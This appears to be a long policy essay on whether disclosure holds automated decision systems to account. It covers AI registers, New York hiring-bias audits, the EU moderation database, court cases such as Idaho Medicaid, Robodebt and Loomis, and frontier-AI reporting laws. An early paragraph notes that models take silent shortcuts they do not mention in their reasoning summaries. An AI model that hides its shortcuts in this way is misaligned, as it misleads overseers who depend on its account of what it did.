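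A regulator could also require disclosers to state a system's weaknesses along with its reasons. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of AI-written answers, one more reliable than the other. Workers picked the more reliable answer in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 after the researchers added truthful notes about sources or missing information. Only 21 people took part, and in many comparisons they still preferred the less reliable answer or had no preference. The researchers also made sure the notes were honest about each answer's faults, which a company selling the answers would have less reason to do.

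When advisers disclose a conflict of interest, such as a commission, the notice is true, so an investigator will not find the problem by reading it. The investigator would have to compare the advice with independent advice, or with what the same advisers recommended before they had to disclose anything. If the advice has become worse, rewriting the notice will not help much, and banning the commission would make more sense.

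A model's account of its reasoning similarly needs checking against what the model did, such as which files it changed and whether the finished program works. To count the silent shortcuts, Google must have had a way to detect them without relying on the model to mention them. Someone who sees only an answer and a summary of the reasoning has no record of the model's actions to check them against.

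## Do public registers and published audits expose systems to scrutiny?

Some governments make organisations publish records of their automated systems, which outsiders can use to check the organisations' claims. But each organisation usually writes its own record, and sometimes decides whether it has to write one.

### Canada's register

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025), Canada's federal government promised a register that would cover how it used data, how it trained each model, and what it did about bias, privacy and accountability. The version released on 28 November 2025 was more modest. Its purpose was to tell Canadians where and how the government uses AI, according to the Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

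The Government of Canada called the register a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version with only basic content. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so some of it probably repeats what politicians and members of the public had already obtained by asking. The government's target was to publish an early version based on existing data, so it marked its promise as complete in December. By June 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) was advising the minister to mention the register when members of parliament asked about AI.

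Each entry follows a template with fields such as the system's description, main users, stage of development, developer, data sources and results. Das and colleagues counted the answers in these fields, then analysed the descriptions using ADMAPS, a framework for studying how software, office procedures and staff judgement fit together. One researcher sorted the passages into themes, and all four discussed any disagreements. They did not measure how often researchers sorting the passages independently would have agreed, so their counts are more reliable than their interpretations of the descriptions.

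They report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, meaning that departments designed them for government employees. Departments were still developing 44% of all the systems and had only 39% in production, so many were probably not in regular use. A system that only staff use can still affect the public. For example, border officers use a tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register.

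The entry for Fuzzy Search contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, including whether they must act on it. Das and colleagues found similar gaps across the register. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's results or recognise its failures, and about a quarter do not specify the data. Departments acknowledged that some systems were pilots or experiments, but presented others as accurate and reliable without mentioning errors. According to one entry, a system verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but the entry does not include how often it fails. The register covers only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations, and it does not name Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications.

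Das and colleagues conclude that registers like this risk offering "visibility without contestability". That seems right as a description of what the register would offer a traveller whom border officers search every time she flies home. She could learn from it that Fuzzy Search exists and uses personal data banks, which might help a lawyer decide what records to request. But she could not find out whether a flag had caused the searches, or who could remove the flag.

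Das and colleagues' evidence is weaker on the register's effects, because they read the entries but did not interview the officers, lawyers or travellers who might use them, and they wrote within months of the launch. They cannot know whether a lawyer has already relied on an entry in a dispute. A traveller might also have a right of appeal that the register does not list. The Open Government Partnership's page tracking Canada's promise, *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register*, still listed an independent review as pending.

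Even a thin register can be useful to people who know what to look for. Das and colleagues used it to show that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems, although the government says it wants "sovereign AI". They also found that few entries mentioned a completed impact assessment, which a 2019 directive requires for automated decision systems. Another study they cite found published assessments for only 4% of 303 Canadian tools. The register could also help with procurement. A department that wants a chatbot can see that several others have adopted or adapted CANChat, which the telecommunications regulator uses, and ask them how well it works before buying something else.

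### Registers in Europe

Canada could have asked its departments for more detail, as some other governments do. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. Amsterdam's register and the Dutch national one both have a field for human oversight. The British template goes further by requiring departments to describe how staff review a result, what training those staff need and how someone can appeal. These are largely the details that Das and colleagues could not find in Canada's entries.

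The British government made these records compulsory for its central departments in 2024, but departments were slow to file them. The Guardian reported in November of that year that none had registered a system since the rule was introduced, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Still, reporters and MPs could easily embarrass the government over the gaps, because anyone could compare what the rule required with what the website listed.

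A missing system is much harder to spot on a list that looks full. New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under Local Law 35. According to City & State (2026), a spokesperson said the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, but a state audit noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own. Agencies may be using more tools or declaring more of the ones they use, and the list alone doesn't show which.

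### New York's hiring audits

For private employers, New York City went beyond a list. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates that they use the tool. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

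impact ratio = (share of a group that the tool selects) / (share of the most-selected group that the tool selects)

If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool unless someone takes action under another law.

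Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for these audits a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's websites and job listings, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

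The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs a score.

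If an audit is missing, the employer might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that employers can properly say this if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. State legislators have proposed bills to close that loophole.

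An employer may also decide that publishing an audit is riskier than breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help whoever brings it. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with the suspicion that employers mostly publish flattering results. They also suggest that employers' lawyers, at least, think outsiders could make use of a published audit.

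### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and six people spent hundreds of hours on the search and the data. The city keeps no central list, and some employers or auditors erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers publish unflattering results. The earlier study's much lower figure is consistent with this because it was a share of individual ratios, and one audit can contain many ratios.

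Many of the audits were poor evidence about the employers that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit might include little or no data on the posting employer's own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results gave job seekers no information about the tool.

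Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For any group,

s / (n + m) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + m) / (n + m)

where n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those the tool selected, and m is the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

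Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 24/120, or 0.20, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 44/120 and the ratio would rise to 1.22. A tool with a reported ratio of 0.8 could therefore favour women or clearly disadvantage them.

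If all the missing applicants came from one group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure was 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but readers of the audits can't check it.

Some companies treated an audit as proof that their system was unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not include the number of applicants in each group.

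### Who checks the employers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

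The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. An applicant who sees no notice usually cannot tell that a tool helped to reject her, so she has no reason to complain. Even if she did, her complaint might not reach the right office. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

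The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 published bias audits. The department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. They attributed the difference to the department's poor procedures. Staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. In December 2025 the Comptroller concluded that enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

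This is quite a good argument for publishing the bias audits, even though many of them are poor. The department and the state auditors had the same documents, and the auditors found many more problems because they checked the documents properly. But nobody could apply the same check to an employer that had posted nothing, so the Comptroller also recommended that the department find leads that do not depend on complaints (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

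The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. It has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, so a first penalty would be a better sign of change than the extra staff.

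The law changed what some employers do, even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them only for jobs outside New York. It is hard to know whether applicants gained. They avoid a tool that might be biased, but the people who screen them instead might be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish an audit of human screeners.

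Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but dropped the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants the name and purpose of the tool, what personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Cunningham and Witt note that earlier versions of the bill also required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed this requirement. Courts may consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily, though applicants will not necessarily see the results.

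### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest public record of this kind lists individual decisions instead of systems. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, reduce its reach or suspend an account. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that these statements also go into a public database managed by the European Commission. Before that, companies mostly published totals covering six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary by comparison, because outsiders had seen very little of individual decisions.

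*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers the database's first 100 days, when eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements. Those statements made up 23.8% of the database, so the total was about 1.5 billion, or 15 million a day. A journalist could read only a tiny sample, and finding patterns requires software and some skill in using it.

Standard fields make that kind of analysis possible. Each statement can have up to 35 fields, including whether the platform made the decision automatically and whether it considered the content illegal or only against its own terms. The platform must also choose one of 17 broad categories, but it can leave the more specific ones blank. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that no benchmark exists for this.

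Most statements in the database therefore cite a breach of the platform's terms and little else. Regulation B would not let an American lender give such a vague reason for refusing credit. Researchers have started using language models to work out which clause of a platform's terms a statement probably refers to. That may help them study a platform's practices, but the platform could have named the clause itself.

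The database has been more useful for checking a company's disclosures against each other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) recounts a case in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports, but their database entries did not describe the corresponding decisions as fully automated. The companies may have used different definitions, but in that case at least one set of figures would mislead anyone who read it alone. Researchers could spot the conflict because the law makes companies disclose the same activity in two places. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly found that platforms met the formal requirements but left out many of the optional details that would have made their entries informative.

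The entries' lack of detail has a reasonable defence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applied ten questions about what a decision record should preserve to 25 real statements, each from a different platform. It notes that the database exists to provide transparency at scale and has to exclude personal data. The user whose post disappeared may also have received a fuller statement than the public did, but the study did not examine this. These reasons would excuse entries with little detail, but not entries that conflict with the company's own reports.

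The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements they show and to let qualified researchers use their public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for failing in both duties and for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. It found that X's archive left out the content and topic of advertisements and who had paid for them, and that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive.

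Those breaches were fairly easy to prove, because an archive either names the payer or does not. It would be harder to punish a platform for a vague statement of reasons, since the platform could argue that it had been as specific as was "reasonably possible".

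## When has disclosed information forced a system to change?

An incomplete advertising archive can get a platform fined, but disclosed information more rarely makes an organisation change or abandon the system itself. In the best-known cases where it did, outsiders usually had to extract the information first, and the organisation often kept resisting long after people could see what was wrong.

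### Idaho's hidden spreadsheet

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health care for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to get support at home instead of living in institutions. Each year an assessor records how much help a person needs, and software uses the assessment to set a budget for their care. Around 2011, many of these budgets suddenly fell. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) describes a client whose budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that less support would make him lose skills and independence.

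Eppink, a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the cuts, and its lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret. In 2012 he helped thirteen people sue. Within a few weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system. It was a set of formulas in hidden cells of a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet.

The spreadsheet started from a fixed amount and adjusted it for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives some of the figures for one plaintiff:

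$24,476.75 (starting amount) − $3,190.68 (her age) + $8,881.87 (her living situation) = $30,167.94

Further adjustments followed. Anyone could check this arithmetic, but they could not tell from it whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to deduct for someone's age. Officials could not explain the cuts either. According to Eppink, each official who testified named a colleague who might know, and the referrals eventually led back to where they had started.

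The plaintiffs therefore spent more than $40,000 on three experts, who examined the data behind the formulas. The state had built the tool from only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with. One record contained a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked the actual number. Until the state abolished its process for reconsidering budgets, 62% of the budgets staff reviewed went up. People who sought a review probably had better grounds than most, so the error rate across the programme may have been much lower.

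In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional requirement that government follow a fair procedure before taking something away from a person. He also rejected the state's proposed budget notice for the third time, because people could receive it and still not know why their budget had been cut.

The judge did not think a better notice would be enough. A service coordinator had testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. The officers who heard appeals also had no power to change a budget. He ordered the state to plan how it would find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut.

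The state still has no replacement for the tool, although a settlement approved in January 2017 set a goal of finding one within two years. The state picked a new assessment, but its publisher refused to let participants see the manual, which it sold on its website for $130. The court ruled against this secrecy, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge held the state's health department in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, although he accepted that it had made serious efforts. He added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements like this one. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as having gone "back to square one".

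The plaintiffs' most useful win was probably an interim one. While the state looks for a new tool, it must keep each person's budget at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But people also need someone to hire with that budget, and in 2026 legislators cut payments to the companies that provide support at home by $21.8 million. Some justified the cut by saying that an earlier pay rise was partly meant for the budget tool that never arrived. The owner of one company told the Idaho Capital Sun that any further cuts would probably close her business (*Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal*, 2026).

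### Houston's teachers win without seeing the formula

Plaintiffs in Idaho showed that the formulas they obtained were flawed. Teachers in Houston got a similar system stopped even though its formula stayed secret.

Their school district used value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results compared with what a statistical model predicts. Education Week (2017) reports that the scores counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16. According to Courthouse News Service, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The software company SAS calculated the scores and would not reveal its method even to the district. In 2014 the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers.

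The judge rejected some of the teachers' arguments because, under the lenient standard that American courts apply to most policies, a government can use a crude measure if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. But in May 2017 he let their due process claim go to trial, because they had no way to find out whether their scores contained mistakes. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. Even with a perfect explanation of her own score, a teacher would have needed data about thousands of other people to check it.

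Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, quotes the judge's view that when an agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". SAS could keep its algorithms secret, but the district would have to stop using them to fire people. This remedy avoids the argument over trade secrets that delayed Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to its Austrian customer for years, but it works only if the organisation can do without the system.

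The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already stopped using the scores, so the lawsuit mainly kept it from using them again. SAS has since worked with the World Bank to market its system to poorer countries, according to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019).

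### Robodebt: a known fault that lasted for years

The Australian government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It checked welfare claimants' reports against tax records, often using income averaging. Vredenburgh thought a one-sentence description of this averaging was enough for people to see what was wrong with it. Many people did spot the mistake, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

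In late 2016 the government was sending claimants about 20,000 letters a week, asking them to go online and confirm their income. Previously, staff had investigated discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Now claimants had to find payslips that could be several years old, and if they could not, the system might use the average and send them a bill. The early letters also left out the phone number of the helpline for these cases.

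By January 2017 newspapers were explaining the averaging error, and volunteers were collecting people's stories on the website #NotMyDebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not decide whether the scheme was lawful. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions, so each one helped only one person and stayed out of public view. An appeal might have led a higher body to publish a ruling that applied more widely.

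Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. The government responded by recalculating the clients' debts and wiping them out, which could have ended the cases without a ruling. One client, Deanna Amato, was still owed interest on a tax refund that the government had taken, so her case continued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, and days later it conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action.

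Those payments came before the public learned what officials had known. A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. It also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Claimants used the new evidence to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Split equally among about 450,000 people, this would be a little over A$1,000 each.

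Outsiders needed to know about both the averaging error and the legal advice. The error was enough to cast doubt on individual debts, but the government could deal with those one at a time. The legal advice showed that officials had reason to doubt the whole scheme from the start, which no claimant could have learned from her own letter, however clear it was.

### What happened when researchers named companies

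In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They did not need a court to get information because anyone could pay to use the programs, so the companies could not prevent the test by keeping their methods secret.

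In 2017, each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their results, then published them and named the companies in early 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added programs from two companies that the original audit had not covered.

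| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Darker-skinned women misclassified in 2017 | In August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The improvement among the named companies is large, and the contrast with the others suggests that naming them helped. To measure the effect, however, one would want to calculate

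(fall in errors at named companies) − (fall in errors at companies not named)

and the second figure is missing, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers had also not chosen at random which companies to name, and five companies are very few. The named companies knew which set of photographs would probably be used to test them again, so they could have improved more on those faces than on others.

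Even so, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all three improved so much within about a year, especially since IBM and Microsoft responded publicly to the audit. It helped that the fix was obvious, to train on more varied faces, and that a more accurate product is easier to sell, whereas raising a disabled person's care budget costs a state money every year.

Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is. The second point is correct and limits what the audit can show about police use of face recognition. Better accuracy also may not have been the right aim, since a more accurate program can make surveillance more effective. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon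 and Microsoft restricted sales to American police. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guesses a person's sex. The audits gave campaigners evidence to support their calls for such changes, but the protests probably had more influence on the timing.

### A judge reads a warning

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a car that police believed had been used in a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the answers used to produce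 them.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges, among other things, that the company keeps the program's weights secret, that the scores are based on groups and not on individuals, and that some studies had questioned whether the program rates too many minority defendants as high-risk.

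It is unclear how a judge should use such a warning. Suppose she reads that the program may overstate the risk for a Black defendant whose score is 8 out of 10. She might treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4, or ignore it, and nobody in the courtroom can tell her which is right without the formula or local error rates. The defendant cannot use the warning to show that his score is wrong. Wisconsin Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

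Loomis and the Houston teachers made much the same complaint about secrecy. The difference may be that the Wisconsin court saw the score as one factor among several, while Houston's scores alone could put a teacher's job at risk. That distinction is less clear than it looks, because a judge may not know how much a score influenced her.

Lawyers in Washington, D.C. had more success than Loomis when they challenged a different tool. They persuaded a juvenile court judge not to use a violence risk assessment on their client after finding that one of the two studies supporting it was an unpublished master's thesis. But the ruling covered only that case, and the judge later rotated off the court. Richardson and colleagues report that his successors went back to ordering the assessment and promised to give it "appropriate weight", much as the court had done in *Loomis*.

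### Visa applicants compare refusals

Canada disclosed more about its visa triage system than the company behind COMPAS did about its formula. Canada's immigration department uses the system to sort temporary visa applications from people overseas. The department published an impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' posts on Reddit.

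Although the system's design seems to make it easy to hold to account, public information about it was limited. The department kept its decision tree because more complex models would be harder to explain. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse anyone. In the assessment, only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer, and many of the records it mentioned, such as those on testing for bias, were not public.

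Applicants had different questions. One Reddit user described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada and was refused on the grounds that his assets were insufficient for the trip, and asked, "Is this not enough?" Others wanted to know whether a US visa would speed things up or whether families should apply together. They answered one another with guesses based on their own cases. In one thread, people reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and used other applicants' waits to predict their own.

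Das and colleagues identify three gaps between the documents and these experiences. Officials can interpret the system, but applicants cannot. The documents present the rules as uniform, while applicants think their nationality affects how the department treats them. The assessment rates the impact as moderate and reversible, although a long wait can mean losing a job offer or, for one pregnant woman, giving birth without her parents there.

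The study drew on 3,227 posts, but only about 5% of them were in the groups about temporary visas. Reddit users are not typical applicants, and the researchers could not see how the department had handled any of their cases. The department had made a fairly serious effort to explain its software but had done much less to explain the decision. Since officers make the refusals, a full description of the triage model might not have told the man with C$1,500 why he was refused. He needed to know how much money the officer considered enough.

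Applicants mostly used what they learned for recourse, to prepare stronger applications, and seldom to dispute a refusal. They can ask Canada's Federal Court to review a decision, but that is a heavy burden for someone abroad who only wanted to change planes. They pooled information in their discussions, as #NotMyDebt had done in Australia, but the Australians also had lawyers who could turn shared complaints into a case against the whole scheme.

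### What did the work?

| Case | What outsiders learned | Who could force a change | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Formulas, data and officials' testimony | Federal court | The state restored budgets, but has no new tool | Weeks to get the formulas, four years to the main ruling |
| Houston | That teachers could not check their scores | Federal court | No dismissals based on unverifiable scores | Three years |
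| Robodebt | The averaging error, then the legal advice | Federal Court | Scheme ended, refunds and compensation | Four years to stop it, ten to the latest compensation |
| *Gender Shades* | Error rates by sex and skin type | Customers and public opinion | Fewer errors at the named companies | About a year |
| *Loomis* | Inputs to the score, but not the weights | Wisconsin Supreme Court | Warnings for judges | Three years, and the sentence stood |
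| Canadian visas | Type of model and safeguards | Federal Court, if an applicant goes there | Nothing that the study reports | Not applicable |

Access to records clearly helped in Idaho and Australia, where it revealed faults that would not have appeared in any letter. The Houston teachers' case shows that access isn't always necessary if a court treats the secrecy itself as a reason to stop using the system. Expert help seems nearly essential, since someone had to clean up Idaho's data or work out, photograph by photograph, who was misclassified. But Loomis also had an expert witness, and that was not enough.

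When people acted together, they could afford the experts, and it was harder for an organisation to settle with one person and carry on. Idaho's lawsuit grew to cover all of the roughly 3,600 people in a programme, and Houston's teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members. In Australia, the government could cancel debts one at a time until a test case and a class action put the whole scheme at risk.

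In all four successes, somebody could impose consequences on the organisation if it did nothing. For the face-analysis companies, the consequences were bad publicity and perhaps lost customers, which is how the action cycle is supposed to work. The other cases needed a court, because a disabled person cannot take her Medicaid budget to another state agency. Loomis also went to court, but the court accepted the secrecy. The cases are too few and too different to show how much each factor contributed.

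Protecting people's care during a dispute deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a ruling years later does little for someone who lost her carer at the start. Idaho's participants have waited more than a decade for a fair tool, but with their budgets restored. In Arkansas, where lawyers defeated a similar algorithm, Richardson and colleagues report that the state failed to keep people's hours of care in place during appeals, although due process required it.

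### How typical are these successes?

Most of these cases are famous because somebody won, so they are a poor guide to how often disclosure works. The Arkansas and Idaho lawyers, for example, described their cases at a workshop session called "You won! Now what?", which was unlikely to include people who had lost.

The Houston ruling is particularly misleading on its own. Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who testified for the teachers, notes that federal challenges to value-added scores had failed until then. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a summary of the case, mentions a Tennessee court that upheld a similar system a year earlier. Amrein-Beardsley also told the workshop that most such systems had been defeated when challenged. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier losses unless most of the wins came outside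 the federal courts.

Winning a case can also help people less than it first appears to. After Arkansas replaced its algorithm, about 30% of the people in the programme were ineligible under the new assessment, although the eligibility criteria had not changed. But one victory can speed up the next. When Oregon's disability agency built a 30% cut into its assessment tool, lawyers there could point to the Idaho case, and the state soon agreed to restore people's hours.

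Eppink thinks his clients were lucky that he had time for their case and was naive enough to demand an explanation. His team then spent more than 2,000 hours on the case before reaching a settlement. Other people presumably received the same "trade secret" reply from some agency and gave up, so they do not appear in court records. To estimate how often disclosure leads to change, a researcher would have to follow everyone who received a notice or asked for an explanation, including those who never found a lawyer.

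## Can disclosure hold the developers of the most capable AI models to account?

Most of the people in those lawsuits began with a letter, a score or a bill that they could dispute. The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, seldom send anyone anything like that. Millions of people use these models for many kinds of tasks, and the people a model harms may never have used it. When one of these models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July 2026, the victim's relatives received no notice and had no decision to appeal.

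Outsiders also cannot test these models as freely as the *Gender Shades* researchers tested face-analysis programs, which anyone could pay to use. Developers often use a new model inside the company before they sell it, and some of the most serious worries concern that period. And if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the public cannot wait for evidence of harm to build up, as it did in Idaho. The main readers of developers' disclosures are therefore governments, specialist evaluators and researchers. Everyone else depends on those readers to learn enough and be able to act on it.

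### What developers must publish or report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Brookings, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report on each frontier model before releasing it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and Davis Polk notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

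The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, gives them a way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
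| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Risk framework and a report on each model | Risk framework and other safety documents | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports and company disclosures | Full safety framework and model reports |
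| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that one happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 72-hour figure for New York comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares the two state laws.

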